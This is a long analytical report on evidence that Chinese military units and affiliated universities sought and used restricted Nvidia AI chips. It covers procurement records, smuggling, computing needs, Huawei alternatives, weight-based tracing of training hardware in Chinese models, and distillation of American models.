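An award is better evidence, because a named company has agreed to supply the goods at a stated price. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* notes that Chinese law also requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. When Reuters reviewed purchases of restricted chips in 2024, it counted only tenders with an announced winner. The legal requirement gives more assurance about purchases by universities than by military units, because China's procurement law leaves military purchasing to separate rules set by the Central Military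 Commission.

The largest award in WireScreen's study is for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the 395.99 million yuan contract (about $55 million) to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. The cluster would contain nearly 3,800 accelerators if every node held eight, but it may well have fewer, because clusters often include nodes that have only ordinary processors or storage. The contract averages about 835,000 yuan a node, which also has to pay for everything else in the cluster.

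Chip purchases can go unnoticed in smaller contracts for other work. In late 2022 a Cyberspace Force signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a telecoms design institute a 2.56 million yuan contract for building work, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The contract also required four Nvidia workstations.

Also in 2022, Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, won a 780,000 yuan contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. Sitonholy was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Both facts make it more plausible that Sitonholy could deliver the accelerators, but The Wire China found no record of whether it did. Nvidia says it has done no business with the company for several years.

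Nvidia's list of partners in China includes more than 120 companies. The Wire China compared the list with WireScreen's database and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 from organisations that the United States has blacklisted for their military ties. The customers included subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and one PLA unit. These contracts are limited evidence that restricted chips reached the military. They were worth only about $250,000 on average, and although some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips, others may have been for unrelated equipment. Nvidia also sells lower-end products in China that the controls have never covered. It says that any company may join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive products from it.

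Some awards involve no chip deliveries because the buyer is only renting the chips. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20 million yuan contract (about $2.8 million) for GPU machine-hours to Paratera, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. In a separate award in 2026, a supplier offered the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences time on H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, 20 million yuan would pay for two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running continuously for a year. That would be one of the larger amounts of computing in these records, though the military may not have used the whole contract or asked for chips as fast as the H800.

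### Universities and the H200

Universities publish more detail than military units do, and some have close ties to the PLA. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which specialise in defence research. But they also teach ordinary subjects to civilian students, so their purchases are weaker evidence of military use than orders from the Cyberspace Force.

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* reported that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or defence industry were seeking access to H200s. Two of the Seven Sons, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, wanted to rent the chips for their cybersecurity schools. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had gained access. It found no evidence of export violations and no sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips,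 and many of the requests it reviewed were for about one server's worth.

By November, Reuters had found that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two contracts in January, each for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. In October, the university's management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000) from a little-known local company. A September notice records the purchase of two more for the cybersecurity school, according to AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. Both purchase notices are no longer publicly available.

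These contracts also show why a small buyer might prefer to rent. Each of the January contracts provided eight H200s for seven months and cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the management school paid for a single H200.

The January contracts were for fine-tuning AI models, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. In April, a different institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Those simulations could well have a military purpose, since the university does research on military aircraft and missiles, but such a purpose is less obvious for the management school's two chips.

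Other reviews found similar purchases. Eduardo Baptista, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, described a notice from Beihang for a workstation with four A100s and one from the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, for a server with eight. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The group considers this an undercount because it tallied only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

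Some of the buyers in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) wanted chips for uses far from combat. One maritime university sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control container terminals remotely, a purchase C4ADS labels as not yet awarded. For *Deep Learning* (2026), WireScreen reviewed 54 records from Tsinghua University, a leading civilian university, and found awards for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. Many kinds of Chinese institutions can evidently buy restricted chips, which makes it more likely that a military buyer could too.

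### Delivery and use

Very little public evidence shows whether chips were delivered after a contract was awarded. The university notices come closest, because some of them report a completed purchase. A few contracts also have terms that make delivery more likely. Burgiss found that Tsinghua's July 2024 contract for H800s required delivery within ten working days of signing. A supplier could hardly have agreed to that unless it already had the chips or knew exactly where to get them.

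The best evidence of use is Bloomberg's finding that several blacklisted universities and laboratories state on their own websites that they run older Nvidia chips. But Bloomberg's review covered records going back to 2011, long before the export controls, so many of those chips may have been ordinary purchases. Chang Guang, a satellite company with 16 A800s, is another documented user, but it is not a PLA unit.

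Even a confirmed delivery to a military unit would not establish what the chips were for. The New York Times notes that some military buyers may have wanted to take Nvidia's chips apart to look for vulnerabilities or copy the design. Other equipment on the same order can help to identify the purpose. In 2023 one cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with security devices from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks this combination fits a test range for practising attacks on networks. That seems a reasonable guess, since all four brands are common on American networks, but organisations also buy such devices to protect themselves.

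### Smuggled, old or resold

Purchasing records rarely show whether a chip was smuggled. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) gives an example. In June 2026 the centre, which has been on the Entity List since 2021, announced a 148,500 yuan award for two products, listed as "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark".

Nvidia cannot send the standard RTX 5090, a graphics card, to China without a licence. But it also makes versions for China, the 5090 D and 5090 D v2, and the centre may have left off the "D". Nvidia's Chinese website advertises the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, for sale in China. The notice listed the brand as "Yixin", which is the Chinese supplier's brand, and the quantity as "one batch".

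So the award doesn't show how many cards the centre ordered, or whether anyone smuggled them. The supplier could have bought everything in China and still broken American rules, because the centre is on the Entity List and supplying it requires a licence, even for products on general sale there.

A chip's model is often the best clue to how it reached China. An A100 or A800 that a university bought in 2026 could be old stock that nobody had to smuggle, even if the dealer lacked the American licence needed to resell it. Nvidia had hardly begun to ship the H100 when the restrictions arrived, so if the PLA laboratory did receive its sixteen H100s in 2025, they very probably entered China illegally.

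Smugglers may have brought the H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical into China, or a buyer with a licence may have resold them. Resale is less likely, because very few licensed H200s had reached China by July 2026, and Reuters had already reported small quantities arriving by indirect routes. In either case, the university is blacklisted, so its supplier almost certainly lacked the necessary licence. The arrangement to rent H200s may have been legal in January 2026 if the servers were outside China, but the records give almost no information about where they were.

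### "Directly and irrefutably"

Costello told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The same article reports that the records show that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but not that they delivered them. "Directly" is therefore wrong, because Costello has to infer the delivery from the agreement.

At least some of these awards probably led to deliveries. Military units kept placing orders for years, which they would have been unlikely to do if nothing ever arrived. Restricted chips were also on sale in China throughout the period, as the university purchases and the smuggling cases show. If each of 50 awards had an independent one-in-ten chance of leading to a delivery, the chance that none did would be about half of one per cent. The outcomes aren't fully independent, since a single shortage could affect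 many suppliers at once, but it would still be surprising if every award had failed.

"Irrefutably" would suit a narrower claim, that PLA units have repeatedly and openly tried to buy American AI chips, including after the United States banned them. The wider claim is very probably true of some chips, but the records don't show how many. Nvidia has dismissed the total as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", but it can't know that from these records either, and the defence university's cluster alone could contain more than that if even a small share of its nodes held Nvidia chips.

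Headlines about this study show how easily an attempt to buy chips can be reported as a completed purchase. The Times wrote that the military "sought" the chips, while WireScreen's press release described the PLA as "acquiring" them. *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) went further still, although the article says the findings do not prove that every attempted purchase succeeded.

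### Failed tenders

Some purchases failed, which is among the better evidence that the controls have had an effect. Costello told The New York Times that the Jiangnan Institute appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the United States tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders for American AI technology ended without a purchase, and the institute had to relist them in another form. WireScreen also reports supplier shortages and higher costs.

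A tender can fail for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as too few bidders or too small a budget. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing failure rates before and after each new rule, and comparing tenders for Nvidia chips with tenders for ordinary servers. A few relisted tenders from one institute are much weaker evidence than that. However, their timing is consistent with the controls having an effect, and the United States was specifically trying to cut off this institute.

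Relisting also makes WireScreen's totals harder to interpret. If a unit advertises for the same A100s three times because no supplier can find them, the chip may appear in three records even if none are delivered. An increase in notices after a ban could therefore mean that the PLA was buying more chips or having more trouble finding them.

Costello thinks the controls slowed the military and forced it to compromise, but that it adapted in only about a year. Buyers lowered some technical requirements, brought in new kinds of supplier and hid their own role in the purchase. Research institutes with military links also rented more of their computing from commercial data centres, where a shortage of chips for sale matters less because many customers can share the same chips.

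## What could the military do with these chips that it could not do with Chinese ones?

Most of the AI projects that the PLA advertises would run on a few chips, and Huawei makes chips that could handle many of them. Nvidia's chips would still save the military time and effort, and they may be hard to replace for some work. Probasco and colleagues at CSET studied more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, which are the best public guide to what the military wants AI for.

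### What the PLA asked for

Some of the requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. One kind would gather news, social media posts and business data from around the world to predict unrest or political tension. Another would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Many militaries want such systems, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants them partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement.

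In targeting, the PLA mostly wanted help with the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking a target. Many of its targeting requests concerned the sea. The PLA sought software to recognise submarines from sonar, help torpedoes home in, and track ships by combining data from different sensors. It also wanted models of the ocean's normal noise, temperature and saltiness, against which a submarine might stand out. These models need so much data that some requests included storage and computing hardware.

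The requests about space were shorter and vaguer. Several were for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, which might involve AI or only ordinary orbital mechanics. One request about unmanned vehicles described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The study doesn't count the requests for each use, because many fit several categories, and it has no information on how well any resulting system performed. It also mostly leaves out requests for chips, so hardware needs must be estimated from the tasks.

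### How many chips each use needs

These are rough estimates, in order of the computing required:

| Use | Hardware |
|---|---|
| Running a model that spots ships, vehicles or sonar signatures | One modest chip |
| Training such a model | One or two servers |
| Running or adapting a published language model for translation, reports or decision support | 2 to 16 chips for a group of users |
| Simulating radar returns, airflow or the ocean | Anything from one server to a supercomputer |
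| Training a large language model from scratch | Thousands of chips for weeks or months |

Image recognition depends less on advanced chips because it uses much smaller networks than a chatbot does. Chang Guang, the satellite company, trained its image-analysis model on 16 A800s. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Bresnick favours strict controls but accepts that several military uses, particularly computer vision, don't necessarily require advanced chips. Data-centre chips also use too much power for a small drone, since an H100 can draw 700 watts.

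A language model first needs enough memory to hold its weights. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, according to McFaul and Bresnick. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model, but the 20 gigabytes left for the text it is processing would be tight for long documents or several users. Sixteen chips could comfortably run four copies of the model, each on four chips. The laboratory's other choice, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, needs 64 gigabytes and would just fit on one chip.

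Adapting a published model to military material takes little computing. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books, would take about 36 chip-hours, which is a little over two hours on sixteen chips. A laboratory ten times less efficient would still finish within a day on the same number of chips.

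Training V3 itself takes far more computing, at 2.788 million chip-hours. That would take about 20 years on sixteen chips, or about a month on 3,800, the most that the defence university's cluster could hold.

This comparison assumes that every chip matches an H800, that none fails and that each added chip speeds up the work in proportion. It also leaves out the experiments that DeepSeek needed before the final run. The 20-year figure for sixteen chips is only a measure of the work, because they don't have enough memory to train V3. They have 1,280 gigabytes in total, while V3's weights alone would take up 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more than that. The sixteen chips could still run the finished V3, because DeepSeek publishes most of its weights in a one-byte format.

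A military cluster of 3,800 chips could reproduce a model as good as DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December 2024, if its engineers were as skilled as DeepSeek's. The leading models of 2026 took far more computing to train. The military would have little reason to reproduce an older model, because it can download a newer one for free.

A weapons designer can always use more chips to get a finer simulation, whereas a translator whose model already runs smoothly gains little from them. If engineers halve the width of the cells in a three-dimensional model of the air around a missile, they get eight times as many cells. They usually have to halve the time step too, so the computer does about sixteen times the work.

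### Nvidia's 100,000 chips

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. WireScreen's purchasing records list far fewer. Nvidia therefore argues that China's military must rely at least partly on Chinese chipmakers, and calls the idea that it depends on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly".

A leading company uses a network of 100,000 chips to train its largest models or to serve millions of customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives roughly that number for the cluster in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its models. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s instead aimed to use models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had already trained. Nvidia is right that a few hundred of its chips could not produce a world-leading model, but they could run a published model for dozens of laboratories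 and headquarters.

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial companies develop China's most capable models and the PLA then adopts them. Their argument is about running models on smuggled chips and doesn't depend on the PLA training leading models itself, so Nvidia's figure doesn't refute it. But the argument doesn't show that the chips have to come from Nvidia.

Calcalist (2025) reported that Rizzo also said using restricted products for military purposes would be a "nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance". That is an overstatement, because blacklisted Chinese laboratories openly say that they run older Nvidia chips. Lack of support is a serious problem for a cluster of thousands of chips, in which parts fail all the time, but a much smaller one for a single server, because Nvidia's basic software is free to download and any competent dealer can replace a faulty card.

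Nvidia's best argument is that China has enough of its own chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. Most of these were Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and the projection assumed H20 deliveries that the April 2025 licence requirement then interrupted. But 1.9 million were Huawei chips, made over two years. The New York Times cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Huawei will make millions more in 2026. Nvidia therefore seems to be right that Chinese chips number in the millions, though Chinese companies would dispute that there is a surplus.

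### What Huawei can supply

Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and even that would fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the 950PR, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than Taiwan's TSMC does. DeepSeek alone wants 160,000 Huawei chips for a data centre. Production of the 950DT, a more capable chip, may reach only the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*.

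The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator. South Korean and American companies dominate the market, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of advanced types to China. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically for several times what foreign buyers pay. The price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, and the price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

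Huawei's chips are also slower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified to Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than the best Chinese ones. Bresnick writes that 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

Those figures matter a great deal in a race to train the best model. They matter less to a military laboratory, whose alternative to a Huawei chip is usually an A100 from 2020 or an H100 from 2022, because Huawei's chips are much closer to those in performance. A laboratory can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them, since requests from different users don't depend on one another. The extra servers need space and electricity, which could be a problem on a ship but hardly matters at a base on land.

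Memory and software are more likely to cause problems. According to The Standard, the 950PR is designed to process a user's request, and the 950DT to train models and generate the reply. Generating a reply requires especially fast memory because the chip must reread the model's weights for every token. Huawei had promised the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so military buyers have had to use older or less suitable chips for most of the year.

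Programmers normally write AI software for Nvidia's chips using a system called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and CANN before releasing it in April 2026, and that Huawei adapted its large Ascend systems to run V4 from the first day. A PLA unit can therefore run V4 without Nvidia chips. Other models may take more work. According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei's stated goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model, which implies that some models still don't run on them, or don't run well.

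### The PLA's own move to Chinese chips

In 2020, the Chinese military had almost no domestic alternative to American AI chips. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records from that year and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design.

By 2025 some PLA suppliers were advertising that their hardware was Chinese. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes one in Shanxi called 100 Trust, which builds mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. It has won contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and other defence bodies. Ten million yuan would buy about 90 Ascend 910C boards at September 2026 prices, so these contracts are at least as large as most of the Nvidia purchases in the public records.

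Cheung also told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend, but it reviewed purchasing notices and patents and found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

Official policy also favours Chinese chips. China has regulations that encourage its military to buy domestic technology, and it has told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Chinese military researchers have welcomed DeepSeek partly because, they say, its efficiency lets them do advanced work on weaker Chinese processors. Cheung and Lau report that defence institutes also found erratic delays and tests too small to be reliable, so the researchers' enthusiasm does not prove that the systems perform well.

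Some buyers that appear to have switched to Chinese chips may still be getting Nvidia ones, because sellers can put Nvidia chips in Chinese-branded servers. According to the website Live in the Future, the same two Jamestown analysts later found that several universities had asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory in tenders from late 2025. That matched Nvidia's H200 but no Chinese chip then in production. These were not military tenders, but a PLA unit under the same pressure to buy Chinese chips could do the same.

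### Why some units still want Nvidia

The A100, the chip that military buyers named most often, went on sale when Chinese alternatives were few and poor, which explains some of the requests. A laboratory that built its software around CUDA in 2021 has a good reason to order more of the same chips, because moving the code to CANN takes skilled programmers and time that a project with a six-month deadline may not have. Live in the Future reports that some of the universities' tenders explicitly required CUDA compatibility.

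Nvidia's chips are probably hardest to replace in simulation. The A100 and H100 are fast at high-precision arithmetic as well as AI, while Huawei designed the Ascend line for AI. Researchers have also spent many years writing scientific software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CSIS's Gregory Allen cites a Wall Street Journal finding that China's main nuclear weapons research institute repeatedly bought American accelerators. Even so, China has built some of the world's fastest supercomputers with processors of its own design, and it had nuclear weapons decades before it bought any accelerators. Nvidia's chips would not give its weapons designers a new capability, but they would let them test more variations in the same time.

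Buyers think Nvidia's chips are worth paying extra for. Northwestern Polytechnical's management school paid more than five times the price of a 950PR for each of its H200s. It may have done so because H200s perform better, because their software is easier to use, or because a local dealer had them in stock. None of these reasons would mean the work could not be done on Chinese chips.

Some China experts argue that large-scale smuggling would be unnecessary if China had comparable technology, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). The smuggling is convincing evidence that China as a whole lacks enough good chips. It is much weaker evidence that the military does, because most known users of smuggled chips are commercial companies whose needs are far greater than the military's.

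### Would a national shortage reach the military?

China could be badly short of chips while its military had all it needed. If every one of the 9,000 requests in the CSET collection had required its own server with eight accelerators, the total would be 72,000 chips over two years. That is 36,000 a year, or about 5 per cent of the 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. The real figure for these projects must be much lower, since many of the requests were for things like cameras and software. Secret projects would add an unknown amount.

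Chinese chips might still be enough if the military used AI more widely. If sixteen chips could serve 200 people at once, a language model for 50,000 simultaneous users would take 4,000 chips. But AI agents that work around the clock, or software that analyzes thousands of live video feeds, could require many times more. The PLA's public requests are mostly for prototypes, so it is hard to tell from them how many chips it would need if the prototypes succeeded.

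All of this assumes that the military can get chips ahead of companies, and there is little evidence that it does. A PLA laboratory usually advertises for a supplier like any other buyer, often with a small budget, and the supplier has to find the chips in the same market as ByteDance and Alibaba. Even the Jiangnan Institute's tenders sometimes failed. Channel Insider reports that DeepSeek has asked officials to press Huawei for faster delivery. The government can evidently influence who gets chips, but companies are lobbying for them too.

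In a crisis, the Chinese government could presumably order Huawei to supply the PLA first. In peacetime, a shortage can delay a laboratory's work for months even if the country has a million chips elsewhere. Bresnick recommends that American planners treat the controls as a way to gain time. For the PLA's direct use of chips, the public evidence supports claims of delay and inconvenience but nothing more serious, except perhaps in simulation.

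Even if the PLA gets every chip it asks for, it still depends on commercial companies for its language models, and those companies cannot all get priority for chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to compute, partly due to American controls, was holding back Chinese AI laboratories, especially start-ups. Smuggled chips that help DeepSeek or Alibaba build a better model could therefore help the PLA more than the same chips would in its own laboratories.

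## Do diverted chips train the AI models that the Chinese military uses?

The PLA can benefit from diverted chips that it never owns. A commercial laboratory could train a language model on Nvidia chips and publish the weights. A military contractor could then adapt the model and install it on a military unit's existing servers, which may contain only Huawei chips. But diversion adds to military power this way only if the laboratory used diverted chips and the PLA would otherwise have had to wait for an equally good model or do without one.

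### What the PLA has asked for

McFaul and Bresnick read PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In August 2025, one unit wanted a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract key information, answer questions, draft text, compare images and analyse flight paths. The PLA also requested DeepSeek-based software to command a group of unmanned vehicles and, separately, a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. Other units wanted the models for cyber operations. In April 2026, they said a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases was forthcoming.

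Any large bureaucracy could have written the August list, apart from the flight paths. The request about unmanned vehicles sounds more alarming, but a language model would more plausibly turn a commander's instructions into tasks for other software than steer drones. Language models are slow and make mistakes, so they are poorly suited to steering.

Some requests led to contracts. Cheung and Lau, of the Jamestown Foundation, found that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the foundation has documented dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work. It relies on a defence contractor's claim to have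 supplied one for analysing public information. Contractors have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but it would be surprising if none of the dozens of contracts had produced a working system.

American officials say that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That would be a good reason to blacklist the company, but the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without its help, because anyone can download them.

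### DeepSeek's legal chips and alleged smuggled ones

When the PLA published those 2025 requests, DeepSeek's main models were V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Training V3 took the equivalent of about 2,000 H800s running for two months. Nvidia was allowed to sell H800s to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 without any diverted chips.

Staff at the American chipmaker Nvidia also helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. NTD's *Nvidia Helped Chinese DeepSeek AI Firm Now Linked to Military* quotes the letter, which cites Nvidia's own records. The committee says Nvidia's stated purpose was to promote AI development and improve its own products.

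In at least one case, the PLA may have wanted a model that was largely American. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 planned to use "DeepSeek-70B", which was probably DeepSeek's adaptation of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. If so, Meta did most of the training, and export controls on China could not have prevented that training.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP said that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by getting around export controls. That is about thirty times as many as the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model required. DeepSeek would have needed some of the rest for experiments and for serving its users, and the total may include chips it bought before the United States restricted them. The committee's wording is too cautious to support the claim that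 DeepSeek smuggled 60,000 chips.

The more specific smuggling allegations concern V4, which came out in April 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Six unnamed people said smugglers sent servers to data centres in countries that could legally receive them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. The smugglers dismantled the servers after they had passed inspection by equipment companies, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

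Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it, Gizmodo reported. But prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe a similar deception, in which dummy servers stood in for the real ones. DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training the new model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025).

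In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but predicted that the company would remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official also said the chips were in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has advertised a data-centre job there, which makes the location more believable but doesn't show which chips the company uses there.

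### Traces in the published weights

Until November 2026, the public case against DeepSeek rested mostly on unnamed sources. Then Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a group called Unemployment Labs, found traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights of V4 and several other Chinese models.

Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the chip divides the work among thousands of parallel workers. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has, so different chips put the same numbers in different positions in the weights. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

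Training then changes nearly all of these numbers. A few survive, such as the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that would reproduce the surviving numbers. He then ran the same software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash, one of the V4 models. An H100, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, reproduced none of them. With V3, the result was reversed.

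DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same patterns with about half of its processing units switched off. DePue ruled out that explanation for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so using it would hardly clear the companies.

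So DeepSeek almost certainly had access to Blackwells. As The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes, DePue's report does not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. The method identifies only the chip that created the model's starting weights. DeepSeek could have trained the model on other hardware, but software normally creates the starting weights on the same cluster that trains the model.

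The method also can't distinguish legal Hopper chips from smuggled ones, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern in a model's weights. V3's weights are consistent with DeepSeek's account of training on H800s, but they would show the same pattern if it had used smuggled H100s.

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line. Kratsios published no evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately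 respond, according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

DePue's results support Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. He found that K3's starting weights match those produced by a GB200 or GB300, and a GB200 he rented reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested. The weights contain no information about Thailand.

Whether these chips count as diverted depends on whether Moonshot "acquired" them or only "accessed" them. Moonshot's supplier would have needed a licence to sell it such servers, even for use in Thailand. Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) that officials feared some Chinese firms had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries anyway. But a company that only rented time in a Thai data centre needed no licence before 19 November 2026. If Moonshot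 only rented time, and the data centre was entitled to its chips, Moonshot trained K3 on restricted chips that had not been diverted.

### Alibaba and Zhipu

Alibaba's Qwen models also appear in the PLA's requests. The newest ones DePue examined still carry the Hopper pattern, as do Zhipu's, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Alibaba could have bought many H800s legally in 2023. It was also reportedly the destination of the Super Micro servers, which it denies receiving. Nobody has publicly linked a particular Qwen model to smuggled chips.

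Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when the United States accused it of advancing China's military modernisation through AI. It trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips, but the model has only 16 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues think the model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest Chinese models. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the first and longest stage of training a large model.

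Chinese companies therefore probably trained most of the models the PLA wants on American-designed chips. Probasco and colleagues treat this as a reason not to relax the export controls, which is reasonable because legal sales would help the same laboratories. The argument for tracking chips, however, requires evidence that the companies used diverted chips. That evidence is strongest for DeepSeek's V4, which is newer than any model the PLA could have had in mind in its 2025 requests.

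### Distillation

Chinese laboratories also use American models to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, or uses the other model to grade its own model's work. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns.

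Distillation could explain some of the progress that people attribute to smuggled chips. In September, three American security agencies said that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. The agencies also accused Alibaba and Zhipu of having taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. China's government has rejected the accusations in a press release that CSET translated.

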